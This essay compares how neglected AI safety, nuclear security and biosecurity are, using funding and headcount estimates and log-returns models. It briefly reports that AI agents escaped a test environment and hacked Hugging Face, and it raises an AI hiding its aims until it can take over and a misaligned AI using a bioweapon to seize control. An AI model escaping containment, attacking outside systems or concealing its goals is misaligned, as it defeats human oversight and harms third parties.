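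The computing power that companies devote to safety research could be large enough to affect how crowded the field is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable models and customers, under limits set by a regulator. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are weak evidence of the effect's real size. But if the effect is anywhere near that large, a count that ignored companies would miss some of the most important work in the field.

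### Should company work count?

There is an argument that companies would do some of the outside work anyway. Suppose a company funds safety work until another dollar of it brings in no more profit than another dollar spent on better models. It would spend $100 million on stopping users from tricking its models into breaking their rules. Then a charity pays $10 million for a defence that the company can copy. The company now needs only $90 million of its own work, so its models end up no safer than they would have been, and it has $10 million left for something else. More generally, if companies would have done a share s of the outside work themselves, an outside budget of g adds only

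(1 − s) × g

The effect of the charity's money also depends on how the company spends what it saves. In Gan's model, safety research delays new capabilities if it takes computing power from capability research, but not if it takes it from customers. By the same reasoning, a company that spends its savings on customers does little harm, but if it spends them on capability research, dangerous systems arrive sooner and the charity's money could do more harm than good.

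For some work, s is probably high, because companies have strong commercial reasons to stop current models from insulting customers or deleting their files. For other work, s must be close to zero. No company is likely to lobby for strict limits on itself, and few will pay for ways to check that countries are complying with an AI treaty. Research on systems far more capable than today's also has less commercial value, at least until such systems are close to being built.

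Some outside work is valuable because outsiders do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR, an independent group that evaluates models. TNW reports that three of them worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI could have investigated alone, but people outside would have had less reason to believe the results. Such an investigation may also lead a company to spend more on safety if it reveals problems that nobody there knew about.

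The argument also assumes that companies are short of money rather than good researchers or ideas. If they lack researchers instead, a useful result from outside could free a safety team to start on its next problem, and the company might not cut its safety budget.

A more worrying possibility is that outside work prevents the failures that would have alarmed companies and governments. The Hugging Face incident gave companies stronger reasons to invest in safety. If better outside research had prevented it, they might have gone on spending less, and the risk might have ended up about the same. But it would be reckless to leave known problems unsolved in the hope that an accident will prompt more investment. Failures can serve as warnings only if people notice and survive them, and an AI system that hid its aims until it could take over would give no useful warning. Even after a real warning,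 governments might respond too late or with bad laws.

Nobody has measured s across the field, so the argument doesn't justify any particular discount, but it gives donors a good reason to ask whether companies would soon do a project anyway.

A count of the people working on AI safety should include company staff whose main job is to prevent catastrophes, since returns depend on everyone who works on a problem, whoever pays them. It should leave out most ordinary product safety work. Whether a newcomer's work would replace something a company was about to do is a separate question, and the answer varies by project.

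### Totals

The table gives three sets of totals for the end of 2026. All the headcounts are projected from McAleese's counts at his fitted growth rates. The narrow definition excludes the governments and AI companies in his lists, and its funding figure is the total from Manifund's table.

The middle definition adds them back, plus 50% to 100% for people he missed. It also adds about $150 million for governments and $250 million for companies, assuming each person costs $500,000 a year in government and $1 million in a company, including computing. The broad definition adds as many people again for part-time and product safety work, at $1 million each, but this is little more than a guess.

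| Definition | What it includes | People (FTEs) | Money committed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Non-profits, universities and start-ups known for AI safety, and grants from the main funders | About 1,150 | $1.85 billion |
| Middle | The above, organisations that McAleese missed, government institutes and companies' dedicated safety teams | 2,200–2,900 | About $2.25 billion |
| Broad | The above, people who do some safety work alongside other research, and ordinary product safety | 4,400–5,800 | $4.5–5 billion |

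## Is AI safety still more neglected than nuclear security and biosecurity?

AI safety is now the least neglected of the three fields if only philanthropic money counts. Donors expect to commit about $1.85 billion to it in 2026, compared with $30–50 million a year for nuclear security and perhaps $80–210 million a year for catastrophic biosecurity. But governments spend billions on controlling disease and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and very little on AI safety, so it is the most neglected of the three if all government spending counts too.

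### Nuclear philanthropy

The usual source for figures on nuclear giving is the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists totals from that database.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear grants ($ million) | 45.9 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 49.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |

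These figures are second-hand and probably exaggerate the yearly swings. For 2018, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* cites two totals, $51.9 million and $81 million. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, gave 54% of the smaller total ($28 million) or 45% of the larger ($36 million). Its average from 2015 was much lower, at around $20 million a year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The peak may reflect grants that covered several years but entered the database all at once.

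An average is safer to use than a single year's figure. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put philanthropic funding for nuclear security at an average of about $47 million a year, including $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation.

Sources give dates from 2020 to 2023 for the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear grantmaking. The foundation announced the exit in 2021, along with about $30 million in closing grants. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation made its last nuclear grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024.

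Since 2015, the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear work had mainly aimed to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate the stockpiles. In 2020 its evaluators found that grantees had produced credible policy ideas, contributed to small reductions in nuclear material and helped keep governments talking. But according to the foundation's summary, the evaluators saw no clear path to an international agreement on the material by 2030. The Arms Control Association, in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, found it puzzling that the board left the field instead of choosing a more attainable goal. The association also had a financial reason to object, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget. The evaluators judged only one strategy, so their findings are weak evidence against nuclear work in general.

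Estimates of the remaining funding range from $30 million to $50 million a year, and the differences depend largely on assumptions about who replaced MacArthur. Excluding MacArthur lowers Toma's estimate from $47 million to $32 million. Toma expected funding to fall by only about $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. That money was supposed to come from the Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023. Benjamin Todd's estimate that funding dropped from $50 million to $30 million is therefore closer to what happened than Toma's forecast.

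Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes a group of donors who have since pledged up to $10.2 million. The pledge probably adds less than that to the field, because several of the donors already funded nuclear work and may have given some of the money anyway.

Nearly 500 applicants answered the group's first call for proposals. The group gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the group covered about 8% of that amount. Funding the rest would have cost more than all nuclear philanthropy spends in a typical year. This suggests that the field is short of money rather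 than ideas, though a promising proposal isn't always worth funding, and some applicants will find money elsewhere.

### Public money for nuclear security

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds US warheads, also has the main US budget for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. These figures are from its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| $ million, by fiscal year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
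|---|---|---|---|
| Core nonproliferation programmes | 1,865 | 1,884 | 1,690 |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 531 | 531 | 686 |
| Whole nonproliferation account, after adjustments | 2,396 | 2,367 | 2,390 |
| Nuclear weapons | 19,293 | 20,378 | 27,441 |

The nonproliferation account pays laboratories to develop ways of detecting secret weapons programmes and checking that countries keep to treaties. It also pays for removing dangerous material from civilian sites and for teams that could disarm a terrorist's bomb. Hinderstein (2025) reports in *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security* that Congress moved $185 million from this account to weapons in March 2025. That was about 7% of the account, and as much as all nuclear philanthropy provides in four to six years.

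The 2027 request keeps the total roughly level but cuts the core programmes by 10%. Part of that cut is less serious than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) explains that NNSA still has extra money from 2026 for securing nuclear material abroad and is moving the cost of some facilities to the weapons budget. A House Appropriations Committee bill would cut the whole account to $2.08 billion. By mid-July 2026 the Senate committee had not produced its own version.

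The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. Less than half of that is for reducing the risk from weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification and €42.8 million to nuclear safety and security. Much of the rest goes to administration, nuclear power and uses of nuclear technology in medicine and farming.

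Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency refused to raise its 2026 budget in line with prices, in effect cutting it by 3.8%. The draft for 2027 repeats the cut, as the developing countries' group G-77 (2026) pointed out in May. In June the agency's director general warned that it could pay for operations only until mid-August. More than half of the member states had not paid their contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* attributes the shortage to late payment by the richest members. The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget.

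The American account and the IAEA's work on verification, safety and security together cost about $2.6 billion a year. Other governments and other American departments also spend money, so a world total of about $4 billion is plausible. However, the $4 billion figure usually cited in this debate is the average implied by 80,000 Hours' guess that the total lies between $1 billion and $10 billion, not a sum of budgets.

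### Catastrophic biosecurity

People who recruit for biosecurity often repeat that about 160 people work full-time on existential risks from biology. The number comes from one rough count in 2026 by Chris Bakerlee, who works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. Bakerlee included everyone at organisations that focus directly on these risks, even if they cared more about smaller outbreaks. He left out people who spend only part of their time on biosecurity and those whose work reduces the worst risks only as a side effect.

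Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Bakerlee's team, had earlier put the number at fewer than 100. The field may have grown since then, or the two may have defined it differently, but it is very small either way. Only about ten people work full-time on mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules that could evade many immune defences.

The field is also still growing. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter by groups working on catastrophic biological risk, reports three senior hires at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and lists several new or current fellowships. Some of these jobs are also in AI safety. For example, the start-up BioTrust wants to help AI companies check who is using their models for biology.

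Totals for biosecurity philanthropy are much rougher than Manifund's for AI safety. One way to estimate them is to multiply the number of people working on biosecurity by AI safety's rate of about $500,000 per person. This gives $50–80 million for 2025, depending on whether 100 or 160 people worked on it, and at least $80 million for 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation could raise the 2026 biosecurity figure to about $210 million if the whole $130 million it planned for "AI resilience" went to biosecurity. The AI safety total would then be $130 million too high. Equipment spending could also make the headcount method misleading. Coefficient Giving supports ProEquip, which wants to stockpile enough protective equipment for essential workers in the United States, and that many respirators would cost far more than the salaries of the people who buy them.

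The same newsletter mentions Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections. Some of its work may help against engineered pandemics, but its aim is much broader, so it is not included in the $80–210 million.

Governments spend far more on disease. A researcher under contract to Coefficient Giving estimated that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing outbreaks and limiting their effects. Very little of this is aimed at engineered pandemics that could threaten civilisation. Public health agencies tend to treat engineered diseases as outside their remit or as a low priority, while military biodefence focuses on threats to troops.

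The United States has also been cutting back. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that the government has stood down various biosecurity institutions, including central coordination by the White House, and has left the World Health Organization. Coordination costs little compared with vaccines, so losing it hardly affects total spending. But the loss may leave outside experts with more work to do and fewer officials to advise.

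### The three fields compared

The table compares yearly money under three definitions. The AI safety figures are for 2026, and the broadest one includes ordinary product safety.

| What counts | AI safety | Nuclear security | Biosecurity | Most neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy aimed at the worst cases | $1.85 billion | $30–50 million | $80–210 million | Nuclear security |
| All non-profit and government work to reduce risk | About $2 billion | About $4 billion | At least several billion dollars | Probably AI safety |
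| Everything, including industry | $4.5–5 billion | About $65 billion with nuclear forces, or at least $4 billion without | About $130 billion | AI safety, if nuclear forces count |

AI safety gets 37 to 62 times as much philanthropic funding as nuclear security and 9 to 23 times as much as biosecurity. The gap with nuclear security may be wider, since much nuclear philanthropy has gone to keeping uranium and plutonium from spreading rather than to preventing war between great powers. AI safety groups will spend about $1.2 billion in 2026, and using that figure instead would narrow both gaps by a third but leave the ranking of the three fields the same.

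When government spending is included, nuclear security gets about twice as much funding as AI safety, a small difference given the uncertainty. If the true nuclear total were near $1 billion, the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range, nuclear security would be the more neglected field.

Most of the $65 billion is Toma's figure of $63.4 billion a year for US government spending, which covers the nuclear forces. There is a long-running dispute over whether these forces reduce risk. Supporters of deterrence think the weapons prevent war, while many people in nuclear policy think they are the main source of danger. Counting all of this spending as risk reduction would be a bit like counting AI companies' spending on more powerful models as AI safety. If it is left out, the two fields may be about the same size.

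The philanthropic gap is much smaller when measured in people. In 2021 the Arms Control Association employed 11.5 full-time staff on $1.6 million a year, or about $140,000 each. At that rate, nuclear security's $30–50 million would pay for roughly 210 to 360 people. AI safety has 1,150 people outside governments and AI companies, which is three to five times as many, and about seven times Bakerlee's figure of 160 for biosecurity. So nuclear security is the most neglected field for a donor, but biosecurity might be for someone choosing a career. The nuclear estimate is uncertain because larger think tanks pay more, so the same money would employ fewer people there.

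Counting government staff also reverses this order. NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 people, mostly at its main laboratories, weapons plants and other sites. Even the broadest count of people working on AI safety is below 6,000.

Counting past spending also makes AI safety look less crowded. MacArthur gave about $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, and Carnegie has given more than $160 million since 1983. Trace's total for AI safety since 2003 is $3.5 billion, less than six times what those two foundations gave, and adding other nuclear donors or adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap. Independent nuclear experts have had decades to pick the easiest projects, although political changes can undo their work and make old projects worth doing again.

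### Does government money replace donors' money?

Sceptics of nuclear philanthropy point out that $47 million is only about 1.2% of $4 billion. If all the money did the same kind of work and returns were logarithmic, losing all the philanthropic funding would make the next dollar to the field 1.2% more valuable. The drop from $50 million to $30 million would make it 0.5% more valuable, so MacArthur's exit would hardly have made the field more neglected.

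Foundation money and government money often aren't interchangeable, although this argument assumes they are. A think tank can't remove uranium from a foreign reactor, and NNSA can't lobby Congress to shrink its own weapons budget. Toma argues that governments pursue narrow national interests, so somebody outside them has to act as a check.

Longview also funds unofficial talks between the major powers, which can continue when official diplomacy stops. These talks may matter more now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired with no successor under negotiation.

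But some independent work overlaps with what governments do. One of the consortium's grants pays the University of Wisconsin–Madison $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war, which a government laboratory could also do. Another pays $473,500 for an estimate of China's nuclear programme based on open sources. American intelligence agencies surely make their own estimates, but a public one is still useful because outsiders can't check secret ones.

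The overlap can be part of the calculation. Let P be philanthropic spending, G government spending, and k the share of government spending that does the same work as donors' money. For a donor, the field's effective resources are

P + k × G

With G at $4 billion, a drop in P from $50 million to $30 million has these effects if returns are logarithmic.

| Overlap (k) | Effective resources after the drop | Rise in the value of the next dollar |
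|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 million | 67% |
| 1% | $70 million | 29% |
| 10% | $430 million | 5% |
| 100% | $4.03 billion | 0.5% |

Even a small overlap greatly weakens the case that MacArthur's exit created unusually good opportunities, because 1% of government spending is already more than donors give. The comparison with AI safety is much less sensitive to overlap. AI safety has $1.85 billion in grants and about $400 million from governments and companies. If k is the same for both fields, nuclear security has fewer effective resources than AI safety unless k is above about half. If governments spend $10 billion on nuclear security rather than $4 billion, that threshold falls to about a fifth.

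Nobody has measured the overlap, k. It is probably close to zero for lobbying, independent criticism and unofficial diplomacy, but it could be much higher for technical research and training. An overlap of half across everything donors fund seems too high, so nuclear policy is probably still more neglected than AI safety from a donor's point of view.

Independent groups can also influence how governments spend money. MacArthur supported some of the work that led to the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A hypothetical $1 million campaign that raised the chance of restoring the $185 million by two percentage points would bring in $3.7 million on average. That would be a good return if the restored money did nearly as much good per dollar as the campaign's money could have done elsewhere. However, the Nunn-Lugar Act is a famous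 success, and nobody knows whether it would have passed without MacArthur's grantees.

Todd used a similar argument in 2023 to encourage donors to fill the gap. He wrote that some nuclear policy work needs private money, especially lobbying and projects that should not come from any one government. New donors could fund the best projects MacArthur had abandoned and keep experts from leaving the field. They could also fund ideas that earlier donors had overlooked, since few of those donors had approached nuclear risk the way effective altruists do. He suggested that a group of smaller donors give Longview's two nuclear grantmakers at least $3 million a year.

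Todd wasn't sure this would do more good than funding AI safety or biosecurity, and he didn't think Coefficient Giving was obviously wrong to stay out. He also accepted that the work might not be very tractable. He expected his proposal to appeal mostly to people who doubt the case for AI safety but still think the world neglects catastrophic risks. But AI safety grants have more than tripled in the past year, so the comparison favours nuclear work more than it did when he wrote.

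The consortium's first $5.4 million has filled some of the gap, and filling the rest wouldn't take much. Another $30 million a year would double the funding of a $30 million field and, with no overlap, halve the value of the next dollar. That $30 million is less than 2% of what donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, so the argument can justify moving only a little money.

The answer for biosecurity depends much more on overlap. If more than about 1.3% of the $130 billion for disease outbreaks can substitute for donors' money, catastrophic biosecurity effectively has more resources than AI safety. The overlap could easily be that large for vaccines, because vaccine technology developed for flu may also work against an engineered virus. Bakerlee treats vaccines and drugs as a lower priority partly because they already get so much money.

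But the overlap is probably far smaller for home-made respirators or for turning bedrooms into clean rooms, which would matter mainly in a pandemic much worse than any so far. The overlap is also small for some policy work. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Staff at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise it. Someone who designs emergency respirators is joining a tiny field compared with the very large one that a vaccine researcher joins to work on the worst pandemics.

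## At what point does an extra person do more good outside AI safety?

On 2 October 2025, Ajeya Cotra advised a number of generalists to leave AI safety for biosecurity, although she put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and only 1–3% from biology. Her figures alone don't support the advice. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, an extra person does about 1.8 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. Biosecurity is the better choice if it is more than 1.8 times as tractable, or if AI safety has more than about 2,000 people while biosecurity has 160.

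### The case for switching

Cotra used "generalists" to mean people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected than AI and offered plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk. She believed such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. She cautioned that biology was not her field.

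Cotra took the 1–3% largely from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie gave it as the chance, within our lifetimes, of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival. He argued that even if the chance of extinction from AI is 30%, greater tractability and neglectedness could make work on biological risk just as valuable. Cotra guessed that the 1–3% includes cases where people use AI to design a worse pathogen and release it, deliberately or by accident, but thought it excluded cases where a misaligned AI uses a bioweapon to take over.

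Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, objected that these percentages leave out much of what is at stake in AI, such as the chance to make a future with advanced AI go better. He also asked whether Cotra had counted coups carried out with AI. Cotra agreed that people who care about these things and can work on them have a stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thought the great majority of generalists in AI work on AI takeover or more ordinary misuse, so the comparison was fair for them. Someone who thinks the omissions double the stakes of AI would need biosecurity to be about 3.6 times as tractable as AI safety to justify switching.

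The philosopher David Thorstad doubted the biological figure. He saw little evidence for existential risk from biology and had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they feared. Snyder-Beattie gave mirror life as his answer. He had told Wiblin that if someone released mirror bacteria tomorrow, the chance of catastrophe would probably be more than 10%, though not necessarily more than 80%. That estimate doesn't cover how likely a release is, so it answers only part of Thorstad's doubt. If the biological risk were 0.1% and the AI risk stayed at 25%, biosecurity would have to be 36 times as tractable as AI safety for an extra person to do as much good there. But a sceptic who divides both risks by the same number gets the same answer as Cotra.

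Coefficient Giving's staff have made a similar comparison. In a post online by early March 2026, Abbey wrote that biosecurity is probably neglected on the margin, mainly because AI progress will probably make it much easier for a bad actor, including a rogue AI, to engineer dangerous pathogens. Abbey especially wanted new programmes in places with many biologists and engineers, or with political influence over biosecurity, and suggested Berlin and Brussels. The claim is about the next programme or trainee, so it is consistent with Coefficient committing over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

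Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, also urged generalists to consider biosecurity, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it a great deal. These endorsements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones, because Cotra and Abbey both rely on Snyder-Beattie's team and Hazell was responding to Cotra. The team was also recruiting at the time of the interview, which is a reason to check its optimism against some numbers.

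### The calculation

The midpoints of Cotra's ranges are 25% and 2%, so the stakes are 12.5 times as high in AI. McAleese counted 1,100 people in AI safety and Bakerlee counted 160 in biosecurity, a ratio of 6.9. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person in AI safety, divided by the value of one in biosecurity, is

12.5 ÷ 6.9 = 1.8

Equal tractability means that if the two fields were the same size, one more person would solve the same share of either problem. On that assumption, biosecurity already has too many people. The best split of the 1,260 people would put only 93 in biosecurity, so 67 biosecurity specialists should move to AI safety. Neglectedness therefore can't justify Cotra's advice unless biosecurity is also more tractable.

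Suppose instead that biosecurity is three times as tractable. An extra person then does about 1.65 times as much good in biosecurity. But the advantage shrinks with each person who moves, and after about 84 moves it is gone:

- AI safety: 25 ÷ 1,016 = 0.025
- Biosecurity: (2 × 3) ÷ 244 = 0.025

Those 84 people are about 8% of AI safety's workforce, but moving them would increase biosecurity's by half. Together, their moves would do as much good as adding 24 people to AI safety. If biosecurity grew only by recruiting newcomers, with nobody leaving AI safety, 104 newcomers would remove the advantage. So even if Cotra is right, several hundred people following her advice would be too many.

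Recommending that only a few people move is safer. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* suggests that the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial generalists should choose biosecurity. It argues that the field has a plan and money but lacks people who can run large projects, while AI has more need of skills in machine learning, communications and diplomacy. If biosecurity is three times as tractable, five people moving there would lower its advantage only from 1.65 to 1.59, so the fifth would have almost as good a reason to go as the first.

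### Changing the inputs

With equal tractability, biosecurity is the better choice when AI safety's lead in resources exceeds

(stakes ratio)^(1/η)

For Cotra's midpoints, the result depends enormously on the curvature.

| Curvature (η) | Break-even resource ratio | Size at which AI safety loses its advantage, if biosecurity has 160 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 25,000 people |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2,000 people |
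| 2 | 3.5 | About 570 people |

If η is 0.5, AI safety could grow more than twentyfold and still be the better choice for an extra person, but if η is 2, the field passed the break-even point long before Cotra gave her advice.

The next table also varies the risks and the AI headcount. The last three columns show how tractable biosecurity would have to be, as a multiple of AI safety's tractability, for an extra person to do equal good in either field. Where the figure is below 1, an extra person does more good in biosecurity even if it is somewhat less tractable.

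| Risk from AI and from biology | People in AI safety | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 1,100 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 25% and 2% | 1,100 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 30% and 1% | 1,100 | 11 | 4.4 | 0.63 |
| 20% and 3% | 2,200 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 25% and 2% | 2,200 | 3.4 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 30% and 1% | 2,200 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.16 |

If returns are logarithmic and 1,100 people work in AI safety, Cotra's ranges imply that an extra person could do anywhere from the same amount of good there as in biosecurity to more than four times as much. Anyone who substitutes other forecasts should take the estimates for both risks from the same people. The AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put extinction from AI at 3%. Dividing that by Snyder-Beattie's 2% for biology would make biosecurity look far better, but it would compare a fairly low forecast for AI with a fairly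 high one for biology.

The headcounts are also uncertain. Projecting McAleese's AI safety figure forward to December 2026 gives about 1,450 people, which cuts AI safety's lead from a factor of 1.8 to 1.4. Using the wider count of at least 2,200 puts biosecurity slightly ahead. But Bakerlee's count of 160 people in biosecurity leaves out part-timers. If a similarly wide count doubled it, AI safety would again lead by a factor of 1.8.

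All these results assume that the two fields' returns curves differ only in scale, so if biosecurity grew to 1,100 people and were equally tractable, the next person there would do 1/12.5 as much good as the next person in AI safety. The real curves may have different shapes. Some biosecurity projects have nobody working on them full-time, so returns there might still be rising while returns in AI safety fall. The formula would then overstate how much good one newcomer could do and understate how much a group could do.

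### Overlap between the risks

An AI that tried to take over might use a bioweapon, in which case defences against pandemics would also lower the risk from AI. Cotra acknowledged that leaving this out biases her comparison towards AI, though not hugely, since a bioweapon is only one route to a takeover.

Even a modest overlap could change the result, because the stakes of biosecurity are much smaller. If biodefence could prevent 1.6 of the 25 percentage points of AI risk, the stakes of biosecurity would rise from 2% to 3.6%, and an extra person would do equal good in either field. The 1.6 points include only takeovers that would fail without a bioweapon, because if the AI would find another route, biodefence would at best delay it.

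AI safety gains much less from overlap in the other direction. Some AI safety staff work to stop models from helping people make pathogens, which lowers the biological risk. But even if AI safety work could prevent all of that risk, its stakes would rise only from 25% to 27%.

On the other hand, preventing a pandemic does less lasting good if AI then destroys humanity anyway. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, allows for this in a model for dividing donations between causes, which it launched in May 2026. If a user puts the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe at 25%, for example, the model reduces the value of work on other risks by 25%. That reduction would raise AI safety's lead from 1.8 to 2.4. However, Snyder-Beattie's estimate already accounts for how soon very advanced AI may arrive. If he also left out pandemics in futures that AI would ruin anyway, applying the full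 reduction would count the risk from AI twice.

AI progress may also have changed the risks since Cotra wrote. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* reports a trial by Anthropic in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Plans made with help from Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored 2.53 times as high as those made with only the internet. This is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a plan is much easier to make than a weapon. But if the biological risk rose to 4% while the risk from AI stayed at 25%, an extra person would do slightly more good in biosecurity, even if it were no more tractable than AI safety.

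### Is biosecurity more tractable?

The main reason to think so is that defenders can physically block a pathogen's routes to people without knowing what the pathogen will be. Someone can design a pathogen in a vast number of ways, but it can reach people only if they breathe it in, swallow it or touch it. Snyder-Beattie's plan combines protective equipment, cleaner air and surfaces in buildings, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. According to *The four pillars*, the first three are especially neglected and tractable.

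Masks are the clearest example, with a product, price and deadline more definite than those of most AI safety projects. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that a reusable rubber respirator could cost $10 and keep for 20 years, or 50 cents per person per year. A philanthropic stockpile of 30 million for essential workers would cost $150–300 million, or 8–16% of what donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. He thought a crash programme could put the whole plan in place in about two and a half years.

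But a calculation based on headcounts makes this kind of project look better than it is. A team of ten that buys $300 million of masks is spending money that could have paid for other work, and part of the credit belongs to the donors.

Attacking can also be much cheaper than defending. In Snyder-Beattie's example, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its population after the attacks of September 2001, whereas a researcher made horsepox, a very similar virus, for about $100,000. He argues that defenders can still win, though at greater expense, because walls and filters stop every pathogen. That is plausible for a person in a well-sealed room, but nobody has tested it on a whole country, where essential workers have to keep the power and water running.

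How much protective equipment helps also depends on how sensibly governments respond. A commenter on Abbey's post argued that the plan needs a fifth part, a strategy for deciding whether to keep a disease out or only slow it. China, New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and Singapore openly tried to eliminate Covid, and over the first two years all five had fewer deaths than normal after adjusting for age. Several are islands, which makes elimination easier, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of strategy. But it suggests that a respirator stockpile would prevent less harm in a country that reacted slowly.

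People who promote biosecurity sometimes strengthen their case by counting only part of the field. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* estimates that perhaps fewer than 30 people work on the kind of defences Snyder-Beattie wants, so a cohort of 20 fellows could greatly expand their number. Using 30 instead of 160 in the formula would turn AI safety's lead into an advantage of almost three to one for biosecurity. This substitution would be valid only if these defences could deal with nearly all of the biological risk and AI safety had no equally neglected specialities. The figure of 30 is more useful for choosing a project within biosecurity than for comparing the two fields.

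The same comparison also depends on how likely AI work is to help rather than harm. Cotra thought that switching should appeal most to people who find it hard to tell whether their AI work is important or even beneficial. A policy project with a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm has 40% of the expected value of one that is sure to help. If a typical generalist's AI work had those odds and their biosecurity work were sure to help, AI safety's 1.8-to-1 lead would become a lead of about 1.4 to 1 for biosecurity. But biosecurity work could also do harm, since research on ways to break existing safeguards could give attackers ideas.

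A difference of 1.8 in tractability is small for two such different problems, so biosecurity's advantage could easily be larger than that. But AI safety could just as easily be more tractable, because Snyder-Beattie's plan is promising but has no record of results. For a generalist who could lead one of its unstaffed projects, the plan is a better reason to switch than the ratio of headcounts.

### Dollars and nuclear war

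The choice between AI safety and biosecurity is closer for donors than for people choosing careers. Donors give AI safety 9 to 23 times as much as they give biosecurity. If we use Cotra's midpoints and assume logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next dollar could do 1.4 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity at the low end of that range, or almost twice as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety at the high end.

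Counting government money removes most of the case for choosing biosecurity over AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* puts biosecurity spending in the billions of dollars a year, but values it at about $1 billion after a rough adjustment for quality. If AI safety receives $2.25 billion, an extra person would do more than five times as much good there as in biosecurity. A comment on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* cites about $23 billion of US government spending in 2023. Counting all of that would raise the ratio to more than 100 to 1, but most of that money does little against engineered pathogens.

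Cotra gave no figure for nuclear war, so it is easier to ask how high its existential risk would have to be for an extra person to do more good there than in AI safety. The table keeps the risk from AI at 25%, with logarithmic returns and equal tractability. It uses the same value of k, the overlap between government and donors' money, for both fields, and also applies it to AI companies' safety spending.

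| Overlap (k) | AI safety's resources, divided by nuclear security's | Nuclear risk at which the next dollar does equal good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37–62 | 0.4–0.7% |
| 1% | 21–26 | About 1% |
| 10% | 4.2–4.4 | About 6% |
| 100% | 0.56 | About 45% |

A donor who puts existential risk from nuclear war at 1% should therefore favour nuclear security if no government money counts, and AI safety if a tenth of it does. An estimate of 6% would be hard to defend, since nobody has shown how a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone. The case for nuclear giving thus rests mostly on work that governments can't or won't do.

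Rethink Priorities' model is a more elaborate calculation of the same kind. It covers one fund each for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, plus funds for global health and animal welfare. For each fund, researchers simulate the good that extra money would do and estimate how quickly returns diminish. The model then allocates the budget $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score each time that fund receives money.

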